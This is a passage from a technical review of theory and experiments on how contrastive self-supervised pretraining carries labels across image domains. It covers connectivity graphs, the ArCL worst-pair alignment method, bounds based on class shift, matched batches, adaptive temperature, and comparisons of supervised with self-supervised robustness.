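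Shen and colleagues use an example with eight images to show how labels can carry over to an unlabelled domain. One clock and one butterfly have labels, and the target domain has three unlabelled images of each. Augmentation can turn the labelled clock into two of the target clocks, but it can reach the third only through those two. DANN can swap the third clock with the third butterfly without making its objective worse, and ordinary supervised training with augmentation doesn't constrain either image, so both methods can have a target error of 1/3. Contrastive pretraining also uses the links among target images, and its target error is zero if $\alpha > \beta + \gamma$.

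In practice, the features retain information about the domain, though they would lose it if each class shrank to a single point, as the overlap theory of Zhang and colleagues predicts for perfect alignment. Shen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features learned from DomainNet. The classifiers told two domains of the same class apart with an error of 7.5%, nearly the same as for two classes within a domain (7.0%). With DANN's features, the error in telling domains apart was 13.6%.

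### Results on adaptation benchmarks

For most of their experiments, Shen and colleagues pretrained with SwAV, a relative of the contrastive methods that matches the cluster assignments of several crops of an image. They compared it with DANN, with training on source labels alone, and with SENTRY, which also trains on its own predictions for target images. They ran each alternative with its standard augmentations and with the stronger ones from the pretraining, and the table gives the better result. The DomainNet figure is the average over 12 source and target pairs from four domains. In Living-17 and Entity-30, which come from BREEDS, a class such as "ape" may cover different species in source and target.

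| Target accuracy | Source labels only | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 37.7% | 45.8% | 31.6% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 75.4% |

Pretraining keeps up with methods designed for adaptation, even though its loss has no term for domains. Shen and colleagues' comparison favoured the other methods in one respect, because they tuned those methods on target test accuracy, which a real user could not do, and tuned SwAV only slightly. It also put the other methods at a disadvantage by scoring them at the end of training. When they instead chose the checkpoint with the best source accuracy, SENTRY rose to 79.2% on Living-17 and 63.5% on Entity-30, beating pretraining on both. The choice of pretraining method also matters, since MoCo-v2,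 with settings tuned for ImageNet, reached only 32.9% on DomainNet.

The large lead on CIFAR-10 comes from a SimCLR encoder pretrained on the target dataset, CIFAR. The encoder's accuracy is about equal to the 75.3% reported in 2018 for DIRT-T, a specialised adaptation method.

How much the unlabelled target images contribute is clearest on BREEDS, where Shen and colleagues varied what SwAV was pretrained on.

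| Images used for pretraining | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Target only | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| Source and target | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| More related domains as well | 82.0% | 65.9% |

Pretraining on source images alone did no better than ordinary supervised training on the source. The results in this section therefore apply only to domains included in pretraining.

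### Does connectivity predict accuracy?

Nobody can compute the edge weights for real images, so Shen and colleagues estimated them. To estimate $\alpha$, for example, they trained a ResNet-50 to tell augmented clock sketches from augmented clock photos and used its test error as the strength of the link. On DomainNet, the average errors were 27.4% when only the domain differed, 32.9% when only the class differed and 25.1% when both did. On Living-17, the corresponding errors were 36.6%, 21.4% and 19.6%. The required order held in every case, though on DomainNet $\alpha$ was only slightly larger than $\gamma$.

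They then fitted a formula to the SwAV results for the 12 pairs on DomainNet:

$$\text{target accuracy} \approx \left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{w_1}\left(\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{w_2}$$

They measured accuracy as the gain over the worst source for the same target, because some target domains are harder than others. The fit gave $w_1 = 14.9$ and $w_2 = 2.7$ and accounted for 78% of the variance. It worked about as well for MoCo-v2 (79%), less well for MoCo-v3 (60%), and much worse for DANN and SENTRY. That difference supports the theory, because a measure of how easy the pairs are in general should have predicted accuracy for DANN and SENTRY too.

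The individual results are less tidy. This table gives SwAV's accuracy for each pair, with $\alpha/\gamma$ in brackets.

| Tested on | Best source | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Paintings, 67.1% (1.20) | Clip art, 57.1% (1.09) | Sketches, 55.5% (1.05) |
| Paintings | Photos, 54.6% (1.20) | Sketches, 35.0% (1.05) | Clip art, 25.1% (1.04) |
| Clip art | Photos, 53.3% (1.09) | Sketches, 40.6% (1.09) | Paintings, 33.0% (1.04) |
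| Sketches | Photos, 43.8% (1.05) | Paintings, 39.6% (1.05) | Clip art, 34.3% (1.09) |

For the first three targets, a higher ratio goes with higher accuracy or the ratios are practically tied. For sketches, the source with the highest ratio gives the lowest accuracy. The fit also rests on few independent measurements, because the 12 pairs are six pairs of domains run in both directions, with the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ each way. With an exponent of 14.9, a ratio 10% higher would multiply the predicted gain by about four, so small errors in the estimates would change the prediction a lot.

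Those estimates depend heavily on the classifier. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large encoder trained on captioned images, instead of training a ResNet-50 from scratch, the three average errors for DomainNet fell to 4.6%, 1.4% and 0.5%. The ratio $\alpha/\gamma$ rose from about 1.1 to 8.5. They sensibly treat the values as relative, but even the order of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed, with $\alpha$ becoming the larger.

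Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source from target on Living-17, then pretrained only on the images it was most confident about, which presumably do least to connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size, and also lower than after pretraining on the least confident images. Both results held for all five subset sizes. Because the experiment changed the pretraining images directly, it supports a causal role for images that connect the domains better than a correlation would. However, it used only the four classes (of 17) whose domains were easiest to tell apart. Images that are very typical of their domain may also be less varied, which could hurt pretraining for other reasons.

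Shen and colleagues also tested whether class and domain lie along different directions in the features, as in the four-image example. They trained one linear classifier for the domain and separate ones for the class in source and target, then compared their weights. The cosine between class and domain weights averaged below 0.02, about what two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would give. This shows no sign of entanglement but is not striking by itself. The cosine between the source and target classifiers for the same class is more informative. It was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, far above chance but also far from 1, so the best direction for recognising a class still differs considerably between domains.

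### A weaker condition and a better classifier

The random graph treats all images of the same class and domain alike, but real images vary within these groups. In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) prove a result for much more general graphs. They call a representation linearly transferable if a linear classifier trained on features from the source domain also predicts the classes of images in the target domain.

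Their graph consists of clusters, such as photographed dogs or sketched cats, with few edges between them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of any view's edge weight that leaves its cluster, and $s$ the smallest share of any target view's edge weight that goes to the source cluster of its own class. The theorem requires $s$ to be at least eight times $\varepsilon^2$ and at least eight times the largest share that goes from any target view to a wrong source class, where eight is a constant sufficient for the proof. If up to 1% of a view's edge weight leaves its cluster, the first requirement is met when at least 0.08% of each target view's edge weight goes to the right source class, so the domains can be very weakly connected.

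The strength of links between classes within a domain, $\beta$ in the earlier notation, no longer has to exceed anything. This helps explain what Shen and colleagues found with photographs and sketches of dogs and cats: a classifier that separates dogs from cats can carry over from photographs to sketches, and one that separates photographs from sketches can carry over from dogs to cats. If links across domains had to be stronger than links across classes, only one of these results could be explained, because the second task swaps the roles of class and domain. Both classifiers can carry over if a photographed dog has stronger links to sketched dogs than to sketched cats, and likewise for the other combinations.

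With $r$ classes and at least twice as many outputs as clusters, the target error is at most of order

$$\frac{r}{\varepsilon^2 g^4}\,\exp\!\left(-\Omega\!\left(\frac{s\,g^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

where $g$ measures how well each cluster holds together. Extra outputs never worsen the bound, unlike in the theorem of HaoChen and Ma, which needs an exact number.

The guarantee applies to a particular classifier, not to an ordinary linear probe. HaoChen and colleagues average the source features of each class to get a vector $b_i$, and assign an image $x$ to the class with the largest value of

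$$f(x)^\top\, \Sigma^{t-1}\, b_i$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $f(x)f(x)^\top$ over the unlabelled images, and $t$ is a whole number. With $t=1$, the classifier compares an image with the class averages. If the features captured the graph perfectly, the score for each source class would be proportional to the total weight of the edges between the image and that class, so the classifier would in effect compare $\alpha$ with $\gamma$, as in the four-image example. Real features capture the graph only roughly. A larger $t$ gives more weight to the directions in which the features vary most, which amounts to classifying the image by where a random walk of $t$ steps from it would end up. This reduces noise, but after too many steps the end point depends little on where the walk began.

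HaoChen and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 with the spectral loss on source and target images from BREEDS. On Living-17, target accuracy was 54.7% with a linear probe, 67.4% with class averages and 72.0% with $t=2$. On Entity-30, the figures were 46.4%, 62.3% and 65.1%. The class averages were less accurate than the probe on the source, so choosing between them by source accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the target. Changing the classifier while keeping the same features raised target accuracy by up to 19 points, so poor transfer with a linear probe doesn't prove that the domains are badly connected.

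### Camera traps and tumour slides

If connectivity decides whether labels carry over, it should also predict when they don't. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, tested this on Camelyon17 and on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs covering 182 animal classes. The labelled iWildCam photographs come from 243 cameras and the target photographs from 48 others. Qu and Xie estimated connectivity as Shen and colleagues did, averaging over 15 pairs of groups, and compared supervised training from scratch with SwAV pretraining followed by fine-tuning. They measured accuracy on Camelyon17 and macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally, on iWildCam.

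| Dataset | Domain differs ($\alpha$) | Class differs ($\beta$) | Both differ ($\gamma$) | Target score, from scratch | Target score, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 30.4 | 31.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 65.2 | 91.4 |

Pretraining helped greatly on Camelyon17 but hardly at all on iWildCam. Qu and Xie consider this consistent with the theory, because iWildCam violates the condition $\beta > \gamma$.

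That explanation is doubtful. The violation is tiny, and HaoChen and colleagues showed that this part of the condition is unnecessary. The four-image example doesn't need it either, because labels carry over there whenever $\alpha > \gamma$. The ratio $\alpha/\gamma$ is 1.53 for iWildCam and 1.05 for Camelyon17, so iWildCam looks much better on this measure. The formula fitted to DomainNet, which gives this ratio most of the weight, would also have ranked iWildCam higher. The estimates did not identify the cause of the failure. Averages over 15 pairs may hide species that have almost no links between cameras, or classifier error may be too crude a measure to compare datasets.

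Qu and Xie recovered some of the lost performance by fine-tuning with augmentations designed for the shift, such as pasting an animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species.

iWildCam remains hard even with much larger encoders. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports experiments that continue DINOv3's self-supervised training on images from the new dataset. This usually beat supervised fine-tuning, but on iWildCam it did worse than leaving DINOv3 frozen. The best method in the comparison, FINO, also used metadata recorded with the images.

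In object detection, a large encoder can carry labels over without such further training. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) uses source labels to train a detector on top of a frozen DINOv2. This detector transfers well enough to label the target images, and a second detector can then learn from those labels.

### What wider positive pairs add

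If the links between domains are too weak, pairing different images can create more of them. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*. They studied domain generalisation, where training uses labels from several domains but no images from the target. They begin with a small example in which an encoder minimises the contrastive loss on one domain and separates its two classes perfectly, but places the classes of a second domain the wrong way round. A classifier trained on the first domain then scores 0% on the second. When stronger augmentation connects the domains, they can construct an encoder that minimises the loss and scores 100%. The failure has the same cause as the flipped clocks and butterflies, except that here training never included the second domain, so the loss did not constrain its features.

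Their main experiments used OfficeHome, which has 65 classes in four domains. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, with labels from three domains and tested it on the fourth. Adding a contrastive loss to this training had mixed effects:

| Loss added to supervised training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.6% |
| SimCLR, two views of one image | 68.9% |
| MoCo | 69.7% |
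| BYOL | 70.7% |
| SwAV | 71.5% |
| Pairs of the same class, within a domain | 70.4% |
| Pairs of the same class, across domains too | 71.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that contrasting views of a single image harms generalisation to new domains. Their figures support this for SimCLR and MoCo but not for BYOL or SwAV. Pairing images of the same class across domains gained 1.2 points over supervised training alone when combined with stronger colour jitter, and 1.4 points over pairing images within a domain. These pairs require class labels, so the result does not show that a self-supervised method could find equally good ones.

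The full method reached 73.5% accuracy, and most of the gain came from keeping the fine-tuned features close to those of the original pretrained network. With that constraint but without the cross-domain pairs and stronger jitter, accuracy was 73.1%. Adding only the pairs did not improve accuracy (73.0%), while adding both raised it to 73.5%.

Wei and colleagues explain the value of the pretrained features by measuring how closely images of the same class are connected. They link two images if the distance between their features is below a threshold, then find the smallest threshold that joins the whole class into one connected group, expressed in standard deviations above the average distance. On OfficeHome, the threshold was 0.49 for the pretrained network and 2.85 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had left some images far from the rest of their class. On the two datasets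 that Qu and Xie had compared, the full method raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 88.7% to 96.7%, but macro F1 on iWildCam only from 31.3 to 32.7.

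## What can be promised for a domain never seen in pretraining?

A hospital can't pretrain an encoder on slides from a scanner it will buy in three years. The contrastive loss doesn't constrain the features of images unlike any in pretraining, so any guarantee has to assume something about how the new domain relates to the augmented training views, which are more varied than the original images.

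### A guarantee for augmented images

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ARCL*, base their theory on these views. They treat augmentation as a random choice among fixed transformations, such as turning a picture grey and keeping its top left quarter. Applying one transformation $A$ to every training image gives a domain $\mathcal{D}_A$. Contrastive training uses a mixture of all these domains, $\mathcal{D}_\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability distribution over transformations. Their main theorem bounds the error on this mixture:

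$$\mathcal{R}(f;\mathcal{D}_\pi) \le \frac{c}{\gamma}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(f)^{1/4} + \eta\right), \qquad \eta = 4\left(1-\sigma\left(1-\frac{L\delta}{4}\right)\right)$$

The left side is the squared error of the best linear classifier for the mixture. The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ is the average squared distance between the features of two views of the same image. The term $\eta$ depends on how well augmentation brings images of a class together. Each class must have a core, containing at least a share $\sigma$ of its images, in which any two images have views within $\delta$ of each other. $L$ limits how quickly the features can change with the image, and $c$ is a constant. The term $\gamma$ is close to 1 when the alignment loss and $\eta$ are small and the average features of different classes are nearly at right angles.

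This is another overlap assumption. It is stricter than that of Zhang and colleagues in one respect, because any two images in the core must have similar views, and a chain of images linking them is not enough. The theorem also requires $\gamma$ to be positive, which forces $\eta$ below 1, so the core must contain more than three quarters of every class even if $\delta$ is zero. The fourth root weakens the bound further, since cutting the alignment loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces its fourth root only from 0.32 to 0.10.

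The theorem's guarantee covers augmented images, which may look quite unlike the originals. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the training images are grey digits and the new domain contains the same digits in red. If the augmentation colours digits at random, the training views include red digits, and the features should work for them. The theorem guarantees nothing about red digits if the augmentation only crops and blurs. The user therefore has to anticipate the kind of shift when choosing the augmentations.

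Even with random colouring, the bound applies to the average error over all colours, not to the error on red digits. Suppose the average error is 1%. If a tenth of the views are red, the classifier could still get 10% of red digits wrong, and if only one in a hundred is red, it could get all of them wrong.

### What a low average loss can hide

Zhao and colleagues show with a simple example that averaging can also hide failures in the alignment loss. Each input is a pair of independent numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of $x_1$. The augmentation leaves $x_1$ alone and multiplies $x_2$ by a random factor drawn from the same distribution. Each fixed value of this factor gives one of the domains $\mathcal{D}_A$.

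They use the encoder $f(x) = x_1 + \tfrac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2}x_2$, whose alignment loss is $\varepsilon/2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the encoder is $x_1 + 0.05\,x_2$ and its loss is 0.005, compared with an average squared distance of about 2 between the features of two unrelated inputs. But in the domain that multiplies $x_2$ by 20, the encoder outputs $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the original values, and the sign of this output is wrong a quarter of the time.

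Another encoder fails more abruptly. It outputs $x_1$ when the second number is between −5 and 5, and 0 otherwise. Its alignment loss is about 0.004, because only 0.2% of views fall outside that range. The table gives the calculated error of both encoders in four domains.

| Factor applied to $x_2$ | Error of $x_1 + 0.05\,x_2$ | Error of the encoder with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
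| 3 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 25% | 40% |
| 100 | 44% | 48% |

The large errors occur in domains that training would never include. A standard normal factor exceeds 20 in absolute value with probability about $10^{-88}$. When the factor is 3, which is rare but possible, both encoders still do well.

The coloured digits are a more realistic case. Suppose the augmentation makes one view in a thousand red, and an encoder works for every other colour but gives all red digits the same vector. About 0.2% of positive pairs then contain one red view and one view of another colour. For features of length 1, the squared distance is at most 4, so these pairs add at most 0.008 to the alignment loss. A classifier using these features can only guess at red digits, even though a training set of a million images would produce about 2,000 red views per pass.

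Both examples prove only that such encoders exist. Zhao and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning fails to produce domain-invariant features, but whether training would find such an encoder depends on its inductive bias, as with the bad minimisers of Saunshi and colleagues.

### Aligning the two most different views

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, ArCL, replaces the average over pairs of views with the worst pair for each image:

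$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AR}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\sup_{A,A'}\left\|f(A(x))-f(A'(x))\right\|^2$$

An encoder that fails on red digits now has a high loss, however rare red is, because every digit has a red version. Zhao and colleagues prove that if this loss is small, a linear classifier has nearly the same error in all the domains that the transformations create, and the best classifier for one of these domains is nearly the best for any of the others. Unlike the theorem about the mixture, this result covers a classifier trained on one domain and used unchanged on another.

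Their stated bound on the difference in error is proportional to $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AR}}$, but the proof uses the average distance without the square. This gives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AR}}}$, so a loss of 0.01 limits the difference to a constant times 0.1, not 0.01. The conclusion is still useful, but the loss must be much smaller to give the same guarantee.

No program can search all possible crops and colours, so ArCL approximates the worst pair:

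1. Make $m$ random views of each image.
2. Compute their projected vectors with the current network.
3. Find the two views with the lowest cosine similarity and use them as the positive pair.
4. Choose negatives and update the network as usual.

The gap between this approximation and the true worst case shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/d}$, where $m$ is the number of views and $d$ is the number of parameters in the augmentation. Crop position (two coordinates), crop size and four colour settings already make seven parameters, so halving the gap would take 128 times as many views. The experiments used between two and eight views. The proof also assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded region with no part too improbable. The normally distributed factors in the two-number example violate this assumption, and no realistic number of views would include a factor of 20.

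Zhao and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo on ImageNet for 800 epochs (passes through the data) and trained it for 50 more. They then trained linear classifiers on ImageNet and nine smaller datasets, including aircraft, flowers and food. As a control, they used three views per image but averaged the similarity over all pairs.

| Last 50 epochs | ImageNet | Average of nine datasets |
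|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoCo | 70.6% | 72.2% |
| Average over three views | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Worst pair of two views | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Worst pair of three views | 69.8% | 74.2% |
| Worst pair of four views | 69.8% | 74.4% |

With four views, ArCL raised the nine-dataset average by about two points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one. The control shows that extra views alone don't explain the gain. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the average rose from 83.6% to 86.4%. When the network was instead trained from scratch for 200 epochs, ArCL with four views raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.7% to 68.9% and the nine-dataset average from 70.7% to 72.4%.

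However, most of the gain appeared with only two views, when there is no wider range of augmentations to search. MoCo processes the two views with different encoders, so the method can only choose which view goes through which encoder. The theory about rare transformations doesn't explain why this choice would add 1.7 points. Each of the nine datasets is also a new task with a classifier trained on its own labels, so the results don't test how an existing classifier performs under a shift.

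Tests on altered images give little evidence of extra robustness either. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, then trained and tested linear classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 altered with particular augmentations. With eight views, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.4% on grey images and from 86.3% to 89.0% on cropped images, but it also rose from 88.8% to 90.8% on unaltered images. Only the gain on cropped images was noticeably larger than the gain on unaltered ones.

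Shi and colleagues' images, which each join a digit to a photograph, are a better test of reliance on a spurious feature. With SimCLR pretrained on images in which the two always matched, a linear classifier trained on random pairings recognised the photographs with 85.6% accuracy. Using the worst pair of views among six raised this to 88.4%, while averaging over six views gave 85.8%.

### How far have the classes moved?

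A new scanner or a different artist's style may not correspond to any transformation a user could write down. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, instead describe a new domain by how it moves the average features of each class. If $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ in pretraining and $\mu'_c$ is the average in the new domain, the shift vector is $\delta_c = \mu_c - \mu'_c$. They assume that no shift vector is longer than some $\varepsilon$, and that a positive pair consists of two independent images from the same hidden class rather than two views of one image.

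Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, their bound is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}} \le \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{un}}-p}{1-p} - B(f), \qquad B(f) \le 2LR\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{un}}$ is the contrastive loss, $p$ is the probability that a random negative belongs to the anchor's class, $R$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, and $L$ is now an upper bound on how quickly the loss changes with the classifier's score. The left side is the loss of a classifier that compares an image with the class averages of the new domain.

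Alvandi and Rezaei say that large shifts weaken the guarantee, but the bound subtracts $B(f)$, so when they insert the upper limit for $B(f)$, a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the bound lower. An upper limit on a subtracted quantity can't show how large the loss might become. The proof also replaces the loss with a first-order approximation without bounding the remainder.

When the class averages move by at most $\varepsilon$, the loss changes by at most $2LR\varepsilon$, so adding this amount instead of subtracting $B(f)$ fixes both problems and gives a valid bound. For example, with features of length 1 and the hinge loss, for which $L$ is 1, class averages that move by 0.2 can raise the loss by up to 0.4. A classifier that gives every class the same score has a hinge loss of 1.

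The repaired bound still leaves out the new domain's individual images, because it combines that domain's class averages with images from the old one. A blurry new scanner might leave every class average unchanged but scatter the individual images so widely that the classifier misclassifies many of them. Every shift vector would then be zero, and the bound would be no higher than without a shift. For classes absent from pretraining, Alvandi and Rezaei add a penalty for the distance between the new class average and the nearest weighted average of the old ones, but this penalty also depends only on averages.

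The size of the shift may still be a useful indicator. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to images at five levels of severity, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the average shift grew. The results on PACS, which has seven object classes in four styles, are less clear. The accuracies in this table are for features learned without labels and class averages estimated from five labelled examples.

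| Domain | Average shift | Two-class tasks | All seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 3.43 | 77.2% | 30.8% |
| Art paintings | 4.65 | 74.9% | 23.6% |
| Cartoons | 5.50 | 71.7% | 36.7% |
| Sketches | 7.72 | 65.4% | 26.1% |

Domains with a larger shift have lower accuracy on two-class tasks, but this pattern fails on the full task, where cartoons have the highest accuracy despite the second-largest shift. Alvandi and Rezaei nevertheless take the table to confirm the theory.

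Nobody can check in advance that $\varepsilon$ is small, because calculating the shift requires images from the new domain and some idea of their classes. Alvandi and Rezaei show that clustering can replace unknown pretraining classes, but it can't supply the missing images. Someone who has labelled images from the new domain can measure accuracy directly.

### Making backgrounds useless within a batch

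In *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent one kind of failure without using any images from the new domain. They treat each training batch as a small classification task in which every image is its own class. If a batch contains a cow on grass, a camel on sand and a seal on ice, the encoder can match views of the same image by their background and ignore the animal. If all the animals stand on grass, the background helps much less.

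Qiang and colleagues model one view as generated from the other view (the anchor) and a hidden variable $s$, which stands for background, style or anything else irrelevant to the task. They prove that training on batches in which $s$ is independent of the anchor gives the lowest worst-case loss over all the ways $s$ and the anchor could be correlated. The proof assumes that the anchor and $s$ can both be recovered from the generated view, apart from noise.

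This result is weaker than it may seem. The proof shows that the trained model does no worse than random guessing in any environment, but it assumes that every model trained on correlated data does worse than guessing in at least one. The loss measures how well the model matches views, not how well it predicts labels. The environments all generate images by the same process and differ only in how $s$ relates to the anchor. A cow on a beach fits this description if cows and beaches both occur in training, but a drawing style that never occurs there does not.

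To build suitable batches, Qiang and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images from a small set of random hidden variables, to estimate $s$. For each pair of views, they calculate how probable every anchor in the dataset would be given that pair's $s$. They then pick one pair at random and fill the batch with the pairs whose probabilities are most similar to its own. If the probabilities match exactly, the batch has the required independence, but in a real dataset even the nearest pairs match only approximately.

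A user can measure how good the matches are on the training data, but checking whether the autoencoder has found the background and not the animal is harder. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly prove it has, and that identifying $s$ depends on assuming a mathematical form for its distribution. If $s$ described the animal instead, batches would tend to contain animals of one kind, and the encoder would have to distinguish them by other properties, possibly including the background.

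They tested the method on PACS, with art paintings left out of training, and on two datasets deliberately built with spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. In ColoredMNIST, the digits' colours correlate with their labels in training, and the test set reverses that correlation.

| Test | SimCLR | SimCLR with matched batches |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos (in training) | 86.4% | 88.0% |
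| PACS, cartoons (in training) | 87.2% | 90.1% |
| PACS, art paintings (unseen) | 74.3% | 79.2% |
| Waterbirds, average | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2% | 24.9% |
| ColoredMNIST | 12.7% | 23.5% |

The gains are larger on unseen paintings than on familiar styles, and larger on the worst group than on average, which fits the explanation. The method also helps without a deliberate distribution shift, raising SimCLR's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 70.2% to 73.3%. But most of the dependence on spurious features remains. Accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds is still only 24.9%, about half the 50% expected from guessing randomly between its two classes.

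### Learning from several known domains

Knowing which hospital each image in a dataset came from can hint at what may change at the next hospital. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (Lewis, Matton and colleagues, 2023) uses these source labels in the contrastive loss. The method was presented at workshops in December 2023, and the full paper dates from January 2026.

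Suppose the training images are red digits and blue digits. Colour helps to distinguish a red digit from a blue one, but much less to distinguish two red ones. Lewis and colleagues therefore give more weight to negatives from the anchor's own domain. A linear classifier estimates from the current features the probability $w_{ij}$ that images $i$ and $j$ share a domain, and this sets the temperature for the pair:

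$$\tau_{ij} = \max\left(\tau_\alpha + \tau_\beta\left(\frac{1}{N_D} - w_{ij}\right),\; \tau_{\min}\right)$$

$N_D$ is the number of domains, $\tau_\alpha$ is the basic temperature, $\tau_\beta$ sets how strongly the domain affects the temperature, and $\tau_{\min}$ keeps the temperature from getting too low. A negative's influence on the encoder is proportional to $\exp(s_{ij}/\tau_{ij})/\tau_{ij}$, where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to the anchor. With two domains, $\tau_\alpha = 0.2$ and $\tau_\beta = 0.1$, a negative with similarity 0.5 has about four times as much influence if $w_{ij}$ is 0.9 as it does if $w_{ij}$ is 0.1. If the domain can no longer be predicted from the features, all the temperatures become equal and the loss becomes ordinary InfoNCE.

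Lewis and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the images change between domains but the probability of each label for a given image does not. They analyse the gradient but prove nothing about the error in an unseen domain. For the method to help in an unseen domain, the training domains must also differ from one another in ways that resemble how the unseen domain differs from them.

Their experiment used red and blue versions of the digits 3 and 5 for training, purple ones for choosing settings, and green ones for testing. They trained the linear classifiers on 69 labelled images.

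| Pretraining | Red and blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| Negatives from the same domain only | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| With the adversarial loss of DANN | 84.6% | 70.0% |
| Temperature from the negative's estimated domain | 92.9% | 80.7% |
| Temperature from both images' estimated domains | 94.5% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary, with colour jitter | 97.6% | 97.8% |

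With so few labels, the temperature method helped more on red and blue digits than on green ones. It helped more with all 6,930 labels, where ordinary contrastive learning reached only 71.6% on green digits and the version that uses the negative's estimated domain reached 90.8%. But colour jitter reached 97.8% with 69 labels and no information about domains. Lewis and colleagues call colour jitter an oracle because it relies on knowing how the domains differ, which users often don't know.

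The method also needed variation within each training domain. When all red digits were the same red and all blue digits the same blue, accuracy was about 97% on the training colours but close to chance (50%) on green digits. With very large colour variation, the first temperature method reached 92% on green digits. The colours of different domains then overlapped, so the training images already contained some of the variety that colour jitter would have added.

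A user can hold out one known domain to test whether a method generalises, but the result may not apply to the next domain. In this experiment, the settings chosen using purple digits gave the two temperature methods 80.7% and 81.9% accuracy on green digits, while other settings reached 88.3% and 88.1%. Purple is a mixture of red and blue, so it was probably a poor stand-in for green.

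## Are self-supervised features more robust than supervised ones?

The main argument for training an encoder without labels, even when they are available, is that labels let a network stop learning too early. If every training cow stands on grass, a supervised network can bring its loss close to zero by detecting grass, and learning what a cow looks like would then barely reduce the loss further. A self-supervised network also has to distinguish one photograph of a cow from another. Grass helps less with that, so the network has to encode more of the image, possibly including the animal.

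The argument isn't conclusive, because an easily learned feature can suppress others in contrastive training too, and a fuller description of an image may include noise and lighting as well as the object.

### Eight algorithms and two classifiers

To test the argument, Shi and colleagues compared supervised training with three methods that match views (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four kinds of autoencoder, which learn by reconstructing the image. On each dataset, they trained all eight on the same images with the same augmentations, which were standard for contrastive learning.

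Each encoder $f$ trained only on ID images. Shi and colleagues then fitted one linear classifier, $c_i$, on ID labels and another, $c_o$, on a small number of OOD labels. Writing $\mathrm{acc}_i$ and $\mathrm{acc}_o$ for accuracy on ID and OOD test images, they defined

$$b = \mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i), \qquad s = \mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i) - \mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)$$

The linear head bias $b$ is the OOD accuracy gained by retraining the classifier on OOD labels. The shift sensitivity $s$ is the gap to ID accuracy that remains after retraining. Their sum is the full drop from ID to OOD accuracy with an unchanged classifier.

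Two of the six datasets are artificial. MNIST-CIFAR consists of the joined digits and photographs, and CdSprites contains three simple shapes, each with its own colour in training but a random colour at test time. Camelyon17 and FMoW are real, and Shi and colleagues made a version of each in which they could set how strongly the label correlated with the domain in training. At a correlation of 1, for example, one hospital might supply only tumour patches and another only healthy ones.

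The table gives OOD accuracy, with the three view-matching methods averaged under "self-supervised". The last two columns are the reported accuracies minus $b$, and the FMoW figures are for the worst region.

| Task | Self-supervised, OOD labels | Supervised, OOD labels | Self-supervised, ID labels | Supervised, ID labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photographs | 86.1% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
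| CdSprites, shapes | 82.7% | 44.0% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 89.8% | 86.8% | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | 85.7% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Camelyon17, correlation 1 | 80.9% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 67.5% |
| FMoW | 29.6% | 35.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| FMoW, correlation 0.5 | 30.0% | 32.3% | 23.3% | 26.3% |
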